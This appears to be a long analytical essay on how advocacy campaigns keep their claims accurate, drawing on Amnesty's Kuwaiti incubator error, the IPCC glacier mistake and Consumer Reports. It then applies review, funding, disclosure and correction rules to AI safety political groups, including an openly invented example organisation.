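All four movements relied on claims that opponents could check. A ship owner could look up the muster rolls, and a drug company's statistician could repeat TAG's sample-size calculation. The landmine campaign's claim that failed was about the number of mines buried worldwide, which nobody could count. Its sound argument was about villages and fields that surveyors could visit. Checkable claims can be wrong at first, but people can find the mistakes, and the landmine campaign benefited from finding its own.

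Three of the campaigns also had expertise that the people resisting them needed. Members of Parliament knew little about conditions on slave ships, AIDS researchers could not complete a trial without patients, and governments that doubted the ban still needed deminers to make land safe. Officials who need someone's knowledge have a reason to keep meeting them after a disagreement and to notice if the knowledge is bad. Freedom to Marry fits this pattern less well, because the people who needed its partners' expertise were politicians thinking of changing sides. Third Way's *How to Change Your Public Position on Marriage* advised them on explaining themselves honestly.

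Each campaign also made a narrow demand, though AIDS activists made several. A narrow demand makes accuracy easier because there is less to prove. Clarkson could document the slave trade because it passed through a few British ports and left records in each, whereas attacking slavery itself would have required evidence from hundreds of plantations whose owners controlled who could visit. But narrow demands don't guarantee honesty, since Hunt and the Enough Project made them too.

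A narrow goal can also hurt the people it leaves out. Those already enslaved in British colonies waited until 1834 for abolition to take effect, and then most of them had to work for their former owners for another four years as unpaid "apprentices". Sharp had argued in 1787 for including them. We can't know whether a campaign for both goals would have freed them sooner or, as Clarkson believed, would have failed to end even the slave trade.

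## Which organizational rules have kept campaigners accurate?

Landmine Monitor's researchers reviewed one another's drafts, and Freedom to Marry closed once it had won. Other organizations have put practices like these into written rules so that the practices will outlast the people who started them. Most of these rules cover who checks a claim, who pays for the work and what happens when a claim turns out to be false.

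### Separating research from campaigning

Amnesty International began in 1961 as a campaign to free political prisoners. For decades, researchers at its London headquarters established the facts of each case, and volunteers around the world wrote letters based on those facts. A researcher who doesn't have to raise money or draw people to a rally has less reason to want a shocking story to be true. Volunteers generally could not work on cases in their own country, where their politics might affect their judgment.

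Amnesty's current rules require evidence for every conclusion, adequate corroboration, and a three-stage review of each draft, according to Amnesty International's *Ukraine Organizational Report* (2023). Researchers work in a different directorate from fundraisers and press officers, but in the same one as advocacy staff.

The main drawback is delay. Human Rights Watch, which does similar work, has said that its ordinary reports often take six months to a year, though it works much faster in emergencies. A group that waits that long for its own research may miss the vote it hoped to influence.

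### How the incubator story passed

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and kept independent investigators out. On December 19, Amnesty International's *Iraq/Occupied Kuwait* (1990) reported that over 300 premature babies had died after Iraqi soldiers removed them from incubators and stole the machines. Amnesty had interviewed scores of people who had fled, and it quoted several sources for this claim. A Red Crescent doctor said that 312 babies had died this way and that he had helped bury 72 of them. Another doctor, whose brother was a volunteer gravedigger, spoke of 36 burials in one day. A 15-year-old girl had told members of Congress that she saw soldiers leave babies "on the cold floor to die."

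Middle East Watch's *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992) shows how little some of these witnesses knew, although they seemed to support one another. The Red Crescent doctor denied supplying the figure of 312. He had not seen how any of the babies died and relied on what drivers told him and how the bodies looked. The girl was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States, and a public relations firm working for the Kuwaiti side had organized her appearance. Groups tied to the exiled government had told some health workers to keep quiet unless they would support the story.

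Corroboration works only if witnesses learned what they know separately. Suppose investigators give a story a 10 percent chance of being true, and each witness is five times as likely to tell it if it is true as if it is false. Four independent witnesses raise the chance to about 99 percent. If all four repeat the same rumor, they count as one witness, and the chance rises only to about 36 percent.

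Middle East Watch, a branch of Human Rights Watch, investigated the same story without access to Kuwait and reached a different conclusion. It interviewed dozens of health workers who had escaped, most of whom knew the main maternity units firsthand, and most of its witnesses said that no such deaths had occurred. In December 1990 and January 1991 it said publicly that it could not confirm the deaths. Amnesty's passage on the deaths quoted only people who supported the claim.

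Checking the number of incubators in Kuwait would also have raised doubts. In January 1991 an exiled Kuwaiti health official estimated that the country had about 200, too few to hold 312 babies at once. When Middle East Watch reached Kuwait in March, it found that the main maternity hospital still had all its incubators. Cemetery records showed an unusual burial of 30 infants on August 24, but 19 of them had died before the invasion.

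By then, President George H. W. Bush had repeated the story many times, and several senators had cited it in support of going to war. The Senate authorized the war on January 12 by 52 votes to 47. Nobody knows whether any senator would have voted differently without the story, but the authorization would have failed if three of its supporters had voted no.

In January 1991, the journalist Alexander Cockburn called the story untrue in the Los Angeles Times. He later wrote in *Human Rights and Wrongs*, in the London Review of Books, that Amnesty officials had defended the claim by pointing to their careful cross-checking. He also said that the head of Human Rights Watch had told Middle East Watch to say as little as possible, to protect Amnesty from criticism. Middle East Watch had already stated its doubts in public, but it did not publish its full findings until 1992.

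Amnesty's own team entered Kuwait at the end of March and visited hospitals and cemeteries. On April 19, Amnesty International (1991) announced that "the story did not stand up." It explained that the allegations had seemed consistent with crimes Iraqi forces were known to have committed. Campaigners can easily make this mistake, because almost any new charge against a brutal government sounds plausible.

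Amnesty may also have skipped some of its usual checks. In an account on SourceWatch's *Talk:Amnesty International*, Francis Boyle, a law professor on the board of Amnesty's American section, recalled asking London to hold the report for further review or at least attach a list of errors. Boyle is a weak witness, because he also accused an unnamed Amnesty official, without giving evidence, of being a British agent. He said Amnesty never admitted doing anything wrong, which is hard to reconcile with its 1991 correction.

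### Lost objections

Amnesty's review system failed in a different way in 2022. On August 4, Amnesty said in a press release that Ukrainian forces were endangering civilians by basing themselves in populated areas. After an angry reaction, it asked a panel of outside lawyers to investigate. The panel found reasonable evidence for the main factual claim, but said Amnesty should have written that Ukraine might have broken the laws of war, not that it had.

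Several employees had raised concerns before publication. Nobody recorded these concerns in one place, so some later reviewers, including Amnesty's secretary general, commented without knowing what earlier ones had said. Amnesty's own analysts had asked for an inaccurate sentence about satellite images to be removed, but it stayed in. Amnesty's board recommended keeping a full record of objections and how staff resolved them. It also recommended longer reports on sensitive subjects, and accepted that these would be less "punchy" and might get less press coverage.

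### Outside review

Employees who share a goal may also miss the same errors, so an organization can send its drafts to outsiders for review. The best-documented example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarizes climate research for governments. The IPCC does not campaign, so its experience shows what outside review can do but not how review would work under the pressure of a campaign.

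The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), written by a committee of scientists from several national academies, describes how the IPCC reviews its reports. Experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. At least two review editors per chapter check that the authors have dealt with the comments, but the authors have the final say. More than a thousand scientists do this work as volunteers. Drafts of the IPCC's fourth assessment (2007) drew 90,000 comments.

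That assessment still said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It cited a report by the campaign group WWF. The next sentence said that the glaciers' area would shrink to 100,000 square kilometers by then. Yale Climate Connections (2010) points out that the glaciers already covered only about 33,000 square kilometers. The numbers probably came from a 1996 report on all glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the year as 2350.

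Six experts reviewed the first draft of this section and did not criticize it. In the second draft, the reviewer David Saltz noticed that the glaciers could not both vanish and cover 100,000 square kilometers. The authors' note on his comment reads "Missed to clarify this one." Another reviewer, Hayley Fowler, cited research suggesting that some glaciers in the region were growing, and the authors replied that they could not get hold of it. The Indian government objected to a "very drastic conclusion" in the draft summary for policymakers. The authors cut the claim from the summary but left it in the chapter.

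Reviewers miss many mistakes. In a 1998 experiment, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers, who found an average of two. If each reviewer has a one in four chance of spotting a given error, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one of six reviewers working independently will spot it.

But two reviewers had already questioned the glacier claim and the authors did not act on their comments, so adding more reviewers would not have fixed it. The chapter, on Asia, received 1,553 comments. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than six weeks of full-time work to answer them.

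The InterAcademy Council therefore recommended that review editors summarize the most serious objections and that authors be required to reply only to those, but in detail. The council also wanted stricter rules for sources that had not been peer reviewed, such as the WWF report, and a small executive committee with some members from outside climate science. It noted that the scientists in charge of each volume also chose its review editors, so the review was not truly independent.

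Two of its other findings matter for campaigners. It warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility," after critics accused the panel's leaders of promoting particular policies. It also found that IPCC authors had claimed "high confidence" in statements too vague to refute easily, which reviewers checking for factual errors may let pass.

The committee's chair, Harold Shapiro, told reporters that the errors "did dent the credibility of the process," according to Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel*. In May 2011 the IPCC agreed to set up the executive committee and adopted guidelines for correcting errors, as the Finnish Meteorological Institute's *The IPCC Plenary Session decided on procedural reforms* reports.

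### Limits on funding

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products and lobbies for safety laws, has refused outside advertising since it began in 1936. It buys the products it tests from ordinary shops and forbids companies from using its ratings in their advertisements. It gives up a great deal of income this way and has to persuade readers to pay, but a carmaker that dislikes a review has no advertising to withdraw.

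The rule guards against advertisers' influence but doesn't prevent testing errors. In January 2007 Consumer Reports announced that most of the infant car seats it had tested had failed, some disastrously, in side crashes meant to simulate 38 miles per hour. Government engineers found that the tests had simulated more than 70 miles per hour. Consumer Reports withdrew the article within two weeks and brought in outside experts to find out what had gone wrong. The error came from a misunderstanding with an outside laboratory.

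Amnesty International limits its funding in a different way. Its *Global Fundraising Policy* (2024) requires money to come primarily from individuals and rules out sources linked to human rights violations. Amnesty learned early how damaging government money could be. In 1967 the press revealed that its founder, Peter Benenson, had been involved in passing secret British government funds to prisoners' families in Rhodesia, and he soon left the leadership.

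Amnesty International UK's *Our finances* says that the organization currently takes no money from governments or political parties for research or campaigning, but does accept it for teaching people about human rights. Such grants can still help a campaign indirectly. If a government pays for £2 million of lessons that Amnesty would have paid for anyway, Amnesty can spend that £2 million on other work. Amnesty discloses this exception, so donors can take it into account.

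Relying on individual donors doesn't remove pressure either. Cockburn quotes Joseph Atick, a physicist who volunteered for Amnesty, as saying that some fundraising administrators had asked for a softer approach to Israeli abuses in the occupied territories. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a risk that a ban on government money can't address.

### Separate legal bodies

The physicist Leo Szilard founded the Council for a Livable World in 1962 to help elect senators who would work to prevent nuclear war. It endorses candidates and asks its supporters to donate to them. One of the first candidates it endorsed was George McGovern, who won a Senate seat in South Dakota that year by fewer than 600 votes. The Council's sister organization, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, is a charity that publishes research.

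The split keeps tax-deductible research money out of campaigns and lets readers see whether a paper comes from a group that endorses candidates. It requires a second board, a second set of accounts, and records of how any shared employees divide their time. Amnesty's headquarters also consists of two legal entities, which Amnesty International's *Finances and pay* says are needed to comply with British law.

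But the law separates the two groups' money more thoroughly than their people. John Tierney, a former congressman, ran both the Council and the Center for years. The two are open about their connection, and nobody would reasonably expect them to disagree about nuclear weapons. Still, a researcher at such a center may, without breaking any law, avoid a finding that would embarrass a candidate the sister group has endorsed. Separate bodies can also make money harder to trace, as Public First Action's super PACs did when they reported a nonprofit as their donor.

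### Public correction

A published error log shows people which claims to stop repeating. The IPCC's *Error Protocol* page invites anyone to report a suspected mistake by chapter, page and line. The IPCC (2018) explains in a factsheet that the procedure covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. A finding that later research overturns does not count, so people are not penalized for learning.

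Corrections do not always reach the people who need them. The IPCC secretariat told member governments that it was unclear how corrections should appear in electronic versions and translations of reports (IPCC, 2018). Someone who downloaded a report years ago may never see the corrections to it.

GiveWell, an American group that recommends charities to donors, has kept a public page of its own mistakes for most of its existence. One entry, still on the page, describes how its two founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, promoted GiveWell in online forums in 2007 without saying that they ran it, and sometimes deliberately hid who they were. Forum users exposed them, and GiveWell's board fined each of them $5,000 and demoted Karnofsky. GiveWell does not lobby legislators, so it has fewer opponents who would quote its admissions against it, but the entry shows that an organization can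 use a public log for serious misconduct as well as for typing errors.

The log couldn't have uncovered the deception, though, because public correction starts only after somebody has found a mistake. By then it may be too late. Greenpeace apologized to Shell after Shell had given in, and Amnesty corrected the incubator story three months after the Senate vote, when the war was over.

### The rules compared

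| Rule | What it helps to prevent | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research and internal checks | False or exaggerated claims | Months of work, less dramatic publications | Amnesty's incubator story (1990) and Ukraine press release (2022) |
| Outside review | False claims, overconfidence, selective accounts | A great deal of expert time | The IPCC's glacier date (2007) |
| Limits on funding | Claims slanted to please a funder | Lost income | Consumer Reports' car seat tests (2007), which no funder had influenced |
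| Separate legal bodies | Spending research money on elections | Duplicate boards and accounts | Public First Action's hidden donors (2026) |
| Public correction | Letting a known falsehood stand | Embarrassment, material for opponents | Amnesty's correction came after the war (1991) |

An organization could follow all five rules and still conceal its goal. The imaginary Lantern Project could publish an accurate study of licensing, have outsiders check every number, fund itself with small donations, keep its election work in a separate group and list its mistakes online. Its staff could still hide their plan to end all training of large models. Reviewers check a report's contents, which wouldn't include the plan. If the reviewers come from the same movement, they may know about the plan and see nothing wrong with it.

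### Finding out whether a rule works

Careful organizations are more likely to adopt these rules. Suppose half of all campaign groups are careful and make serious errors in 5 percent of their reports, while the other half are careless and make them in 20 percent. Suppose also that outside review has no effect on either kind, but 80 percent of the careful groups use it and only 20 percent of the careless ones do. Groups with outside review would then have an error rate of 8 percent and groups without it 17 percent, so review would appear to cut errors by about half even though it had no effect.

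The incubator story comes closest to a fair comparison, because two organizations investigated the same claim at the same time and neither could enter Kuwait. But it is a single case, and both groups had a tradition of careful research. Middle East Watch may have done better because of one skeptical researcher, Aziz Abu-Hamad, who looked for credible witnesses to the deaths and found none.

A large organization could test whether outside review improves accuracy by choosing at random which of its reports go to outside reviewers. Independent checkers could then examine the same number of claims in every report, without knowing which ones had been reviewed. Managers could also plant errors in drafts, as Godlee's team did, and count how many remain in the final version before removing them. That would show both whether reviewers raise objections and whether authors act on them. Amnesty and the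 IPCC both had trouble getting authors to act on objections.

Researchers can't easily assign funding rules or legal structures at random, but they could look for cases in which a law or a federation forced many groups to adopt a rule on the same date, then compare them with groups that already had it. Counts of published corrections alone would be a poor measure of accuracy, because an organization that looks harder for its mistakes will find more of them. Critics read the IPCC's reports much more closely after 2010, so a longer list of errors since then might only mean that more people were checking.

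Concealed goals are the hardest to study, because checking published claims would not reveal them. Researchers would have to compare what a group told legislators with its internal plans, which usually become public only through leaks, lawsuits or archives that open decades later.

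## How could an AI safety organization apply these rules?

Review panels, funding limits and error logs do little good when the people in charge want to get around them, and donors rarely know who those people are. Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, discussed this problem in *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* in December 2025. Raemon wanted AI safety advocates to build a network of many people who donate and vote together, while still arguing honestly about whether the network is right.

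Two donations prompted the proposal. In 2022 Raemon gave to Carrick Flynn and felt uneasy, because the argument for Flynn was largely that he was an effective altruist. Money from FTX was plentiful then, and people said openly that anyone could get some by claiming to care about the right causes. In 2025 Raemon gave Alex Bores $7,000, the most one person could give for a primary and a general election. Raemon felt more confident this time because Bores had already gotten the RAISE Act through New York's legislature.

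### Why donors hear so little bad news

Raemon blames much of the trouble on "mutual reputation alliances," in which people recommend one another and keep quiet about one another's faults. Suppose a donor asks five people in Washington about a candidate and all five are enthusiastic. The donor can't tell whether each of them hopes for a favor from the others. If they do, their five opinions provide little more evidence than one, as with the witnesses to the incubator story.

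The facts a donor most needs are often private. Former colleagues know whether a candidate keeps promises that have become inconvenient, but many of them belong to the same alliance, and they usually talk only if nobody can trace the story to them. Fear of revenge from powerful people also silences some critics who feel no loyalty to the alliance. Opportunists, for their part, learn to talk like sincere candidates. If every sincere candidate and nine in ten opportunists say they care about AI safety, a donor learns almost nothing from hearing a candidate say so.

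A group might survive all this for one campaign, but a lasting bloc will attract enemies and people who want its money. Raemon expects the bloc's fundraisers to pressure the researchers around them not to question the official story.

### Watchdogs, reviews and promises

Raemon's main remedy is for some people to act as watchdogs who investigate both the candidates and the bloc but don't rally supporters. Rallying supporters takes conviction, and few people can do it well while also judging a candidate coldly. The watchdogs would work as individuals, because colleagues in an organization share a reputation and hesitate to risk it. The watchdogs would also keep their observations separate from their conclusions.

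Two posts about Bores show how the roles differ. *Consider supporting Alex Bores* calls him "the best politician in a generation." *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, published two months before the primary, revisits its author's recommendation from six months earlier. It says the race had become more likely to be decided by a small number of votes, and expands a footnote to explain why. Readers could compare that forecast with the result, which Bores lost by a few thousand votes, but they have no way to check whether he is the best politician in a generation. However, the update's author had also asked people to donate, so even this post did not come from the separate watchdog Raemon wanted.

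The watchdogs would give the most weight to actions that required a candidate to sacrifice something. The best signs are that a candidate has stood by a principle despite political damage or has passed a useful law. A public promise counts for less, though voters can at least hold the candidate to it. At minimum, Raemon would accept a sensible private conversation, ideally with support from someone who has spotted impostors before. Leaders of political groups should also show what they have done to make it hard for themselves to abandon their principles.

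Watchdogs could share their findings privately while a campaign was quietly raising money, and publish them afterwards so that others could judge their work. Parts of this system already exist. *My working group on the best donation opportunities* describes volunteers who assess donations, including political ones, and share their views with people who give more than $30,000 a year. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* reviewed Flynn's campaign soon after he lost. Its author asked several people for comments before posting, and urged anyone else writing about the race to get feedback from other effective altruists first. Such feedback catches errors, but it also gives a candidate's friends a chance to soften a review.

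Raemon also suggests prediction markets on whether candidates will keep their word. Traders buy and sell shares that pay, say, $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests about a 70 percent chance. The question has to be narrow, such as whether a candidate will vote against every bill that overrides state AI laws before January 2029. If a watchdog gave ten such promises an 80 percent chance each and the candidates kept about eight, donors would have some reason to trust the watchdog's judgment on matters too private to publish. But if few people trade, a candidate's friends could cheaply push up the price.

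### Objections to the bloc

One commenter doubted that breaking a public promise hurts politicians much. Raemon replied that a public promise is merely harder to fake than a private one, and that few politicians will say anything on the record about extinction risk. Voters do sometimes punish a broken promise. Britain's Liberal Democrats pledged before the 2010 election to vote against higher university tuition fees. They then joined a government that nearly tripled the maximum fee, and in 2015 they fell from 57 seats to 8. Voters were also angry about that government's spending cuts, so the fee increase wasn't the only cause of the losses.

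Libel suits are a practical danger, because a bloc with enough money to defend its watchdogs is also worth suing. Raemon had no firm answer to this problem. A commenter suggested putting the defense fund in a separate organization from the people making the claims, and Raemon replied that watchdogs would still need courage. American law gives them some protection, since under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) a public official who sues must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. But even a case the watchdog wins could use up a volunteer's savings. A watchdog can reduce the risk by writing that a senator promised something in March and voted against it in June, instead of calling the senator a "sociopath," a word Raemon uses often.

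Another commenter asked who would watch the watchdogs. Raemon answered that readers would, since anyone could check a published review or become a watchdog. These spot checks would only have to be good enough to make donating on a larger scale worthwhile. This answer works less well for private information, because readers can't question a source they can't identify. They can only see whether the watchdog's predictions come true.

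Watchdogs may also start telling their audience what it wants to hear. One participant in the discussion thought that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had begun as fairly neutral and become partisan, and feared that any organization rating politicians would do the same. Individual watchdogs would face this danger too, because a popular blogger also has an audience. Raemon's partial answer is that donors have to care about the bloc's honesty and form their own judgments.

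Others doubted that such a bloc could win. A reader from New Zealand described a small party there that had tried to appeal to voters through good reasoning and had little success. Raemon expected the bloc mostly to support ordinary Democrats and Republicans, not to form a party. Informal networks had already persuaded hundreds of people to donate to candidates, mainly through shared documents and private messages, and Raemon wanted to add checks to these networks. Their record answers any doubt that the bloc could raise money, but it does not show that a bloc with strict standards would win as often as one without them.

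### An illustration: seven rules for the Lantern Project

This example is invented. Suppose the Lantern Project has grown into three bodies: Lantern Research, a 501(c)(3) charity; Lantern Action, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies; and Lantern Votes, a super PAC. A new director wants to end the old habits of burying polls and hiding the plan to stop all training of large models, and adopts seven rules for all three bodies:

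1. **Goal.** Our website and every first briefing state the most we want, with a legal definition.
2. **Claims.** Someone who neither lobbies nor raises money checks every factual claim and records each objection with our answer.
3. **Uncertainty.** We give a range with every estimate and say whether it rests on data or judgment.
4. **Donors.** Within two days, we name anyone who gives $5,000 or more for lobbying or elections, and any conditions on the gift. We fund other political groups only if they agree to name us just as quickly.
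5. **Coalitions.** Any group we start says who founded and funded it. Joint statements mention disagreements that affect the request.
6. **Election ads.** Every ad says that we work on AI safety. We never take opposite sides on another issue in different districts.
7. **Corrections.** We correct errors within a week, publicly and with everyone we told.

Under the first rule, Lantern's briefing paper might read: "We want a federal license for every large model now. We think governments should eventually stop the training of such models, though some of our staff disagree." Some senators would end the meeting after reading that, but Humans in Control, a real group that combines a charity and a 501(c)(4), already does something similar. It publishes its long-term goal of an international agreement against developing superintelligence unless there is strong scientific evidence that people can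 control it. It also lists reasons its plan might fail, such as volunteers caring only about AI's present harms. It refuses gifts from the founders and top executives of frontier AI companies but accepts them from other employees. This policy leaves a gap, because an early employee of Anthropic may now have more to give than an executive elsewhere.

The person who checks claims should also ask why a license would reduce the danger, since the Enough Project's worst error was about whether its remedy would work. The donor rule need not expose many people. If 960 people give Lantern Action $100 each and 40 people give $50,000 each, Lantern Action would name only the 40 above the $5,000 threshold, who are 4 percent of the donors and gave about 95 percent of the money. An engineer who fears retaliation could still give anonymously to Lantern Research.

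The rule on ads would let Lantern Votes talk about drug prices if it added a line such as "Lantern Votes works for AI safety laws." The rule would forbid praising one candidate for supporting Trump and another for opposing him, which Koltai found both main AI networks doing in 2026.

### The rules applied to two real cases

The table shows what Lantern's rules would have required of Public First Action when it gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, and of the people who started Humans First.

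| Rule | Colorado transfer | Start of Humans First | Advantage it might have lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Say which AI laws it hoped Rutinel would support | State its founders' long-term aims as well as its own | Supporters who share only part of the agenda |
| Claims | Check the ads about Bird's voting record | Check whether "grassroots" was accurate | Speed, and a useful word |
| Uncertainty | Little, unless the ads made estimates | Tell recruits that its founders disagreed about how likely catastrophe was | A simpler, more alarming pitch |
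| Donors | Name itself as the source before the vote | Publish the size of the loan from CAIS | The party's goodwill; some conservative donors |
| Coalitions | Describe its arrangement with the fund | Name CAIS on the website and explain disputes over the Florida bill | A Latino group's separate voice; some early members |
| Election ads | Add a line about AI safety to each ad | Nothing, unless it ran election ads | A few seconds of each ad, and some votes |
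| Corrections | Correct reports that treated the money as the fund's own | Correct any claim that left out CAIS | A quiet week before the vote |

The donor rule would have mattered most in Colorado. A June 10 filing by Latino Victory Fund (2026) lists $250,000 spent on television ads and $240,000 on digital ads in the previous few days, but does not say who gave the fund the money. Public First Action could have disclosed the source in one sentence on its website. Transformer quotes Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, who said that groups rarely route money through a PAC with its own electoral history. She compared the effect to that of "pop up PACs," which people create shortly before an election to exploit gaps in the reporting schedule.

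Openness might have done less harm than Public First Action feared. Six days before the vote, Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026) reported that outside interest in the race seemed tied to Rutinel's support for AI regulation. It listed $2 million from Latino Victory Fund. Another group, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent more than $976,000 supporting Rutinel. Naming Public First Action would therefore have added one name to a story that attentive voters could already read. The larger risk was that the fund would refuse the condition. Public First Action would then have had to run its own ads, under a less familiar name and against the wishes of the Democrats' main super PAC for House races.

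If Humans First had been open about CAIS, some conservatives would have stayed away, and perhaps Amy Kremer would never have joined. But its recruits would have known more about the group. Kremer told Transformer this summer that she had only learned what effective altruism was "a couple months ago," and that some people on her team probably still didn't know.

Leaving CAIS off the website also gave opponents something to expose. The Dossier complained that the two people who incorporated the group "did not advertise their day jobs" at CAIS. If the website had disclosed those jobs, Jordan Schachtel could still have attacked their connection to Dustin Moskovitz, but he couldn't have presented it as a discovery. Disclosure would not have ended the criticism, since a researcher at a conservative watchdog also objected to the group's use of a progressive fundraising platform.

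The rule on coalition statements is the hardest to apply, because members can support the same bill for different reasons, and those reasons can affect how officials enforce it. In Spitfire News's reading, for example, Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Republican co-sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, strongly hinted that she wanted the bill to limit children's access to information about transgender people. A coalition can't list every member's motives. But if an influential member expects officials to use a law for a purpose that others would oppose, supporters would want to know before they call their senators.

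### Secrecy about tactics

Raemon notes that campaigners sometimes need to plan or raise money in secret because rivals will act on what they learn. Lantern's rules allow this. Its staff can keep quiet about which districts they are polling, when they will buy ads, how many votes they have counted and what compromise they would accept. Keeping these secrets makes it harder for opponents to prepare, but it doesn't mislead voters or senators about who is asking for their support or why.

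A tactical secret can become a deception if it lasts too long. Lantern may hide its plan to enter a race until its ads begin. After that, opponents know someone is spending against them, so hiding Lantern's name mainly keeps voters from learning who is paying for the ads, as happened in Colorado.

Private reviews of candidates are harder to judge. Lantern can protect a former aide who says that a candidate lied to staff. But if Lantern believes the aide, supports the candidate anyway and asks small donors for money without mentioning any doubts, it misleads them. It could tell them that some reviewers had concerns about the candidate's honesty, but that it still thinks the candidate is worth supporting because of their record on AI.

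### When opponents follow no such rules

Opponents may not restrain themselves. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group, quotes a Wired report that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread messages from Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit. One sample line was "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US," as if the influencer had come across the news alone. Lantern could explain itself in every ad and still lose to a campaign like that. It may also have little time to recover. Gates (2026), the founder of Humans in Control, writes in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that the window for slowing AI is "likely short" and that more funding would help in "weeks, not months." Gates is writing only about funding, but the same urgency could lead a group to deceive people rather than lose.

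The 2026 elections are somewhat reassuring. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while safety groups had become a major source of election money. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Encode's Nathan Calvin argued that a backlash against Leading the Future had brought Bores close to winning. The same article reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had openly defied White House pressure over an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate. These results suggest that the industry's position was unpopular, but they don't show that openness wins, because Public First Action also hid its donors and Bores lost despite much more spending on his side.

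Hiding donors also weakens a group's criticism of its opponents. Public First Action accuses Leading the Future of claiming to want a federal standard while privately fighting all regulation. As Transformer pointed out, that accusation is much less persuasive when Public First Action hides its own donors.

Whether a secret is worth keeping depends on how much it helps and how much exposure would hurt. Suppose hiding a donor raises a candidate's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and one more friendly member of Congress raises an AI bill's chance of passing by 1 point. Hiding the donor then raises the bill's chance by 0.05 of a point. If reporters have a 50 percent chance of exposing the secret before Congress votes on the bill, keeping it helps the bill only if exposure would lower the bill's chance by less than 0.1 of a point. If the candidate would be the bill's chief sponsor and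 raise its chance by 10 points, that limit rises to 1 point. One angry committee chair could easily lower the bill's chance by more than that.

The calculation changes, as it did in the model of reputation, if the next vote really is the last that matters and nobody will discover the secret until afterwards. But a law can pass without making AI safer. Raemon lists several ways this could happen, including a regulator that hands out favors, trusted experts who are wrong about which training runs to control, and a system that works on its first day but can't adapt. A group that hides its real goal also loses the critics who could have warned it about such problems before the vote. And campaigners often believe that the current bill is the last chance, so they would often use an exception for last chances.

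Lantern could write a narrower exception in advance. Its board might delay naming a donor who faces a credible threat, for up to 30 days and never past election day. It could also make its promises more believable by putting up a bond, money that an outsider holds and gives to an unrelated charity if a reviewer finds that Lantern has deceived someone. In the model of reputation, a group that discounts next year by half and has a 50 percent chance of being caught will resist only lies worth less than six months of access to an office. If getting caught also costs it a bond worth B years of access, it stays honest when:

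G ≤ 0.5 × (1 + B)

A bond worth eight years of access raises the limit to four and a half years, the same as for a group that discounts the future by only 10 percent. If Lantern values a year of access at $50,000, the bond would have to be $400,000. The bond works only if Lantern expects to need the money soon, so the reviewer has to rule within weeks. If Lantern's staff think money will be worthless in two years, a bond they could lose only after a three-year investigation would not deter them.
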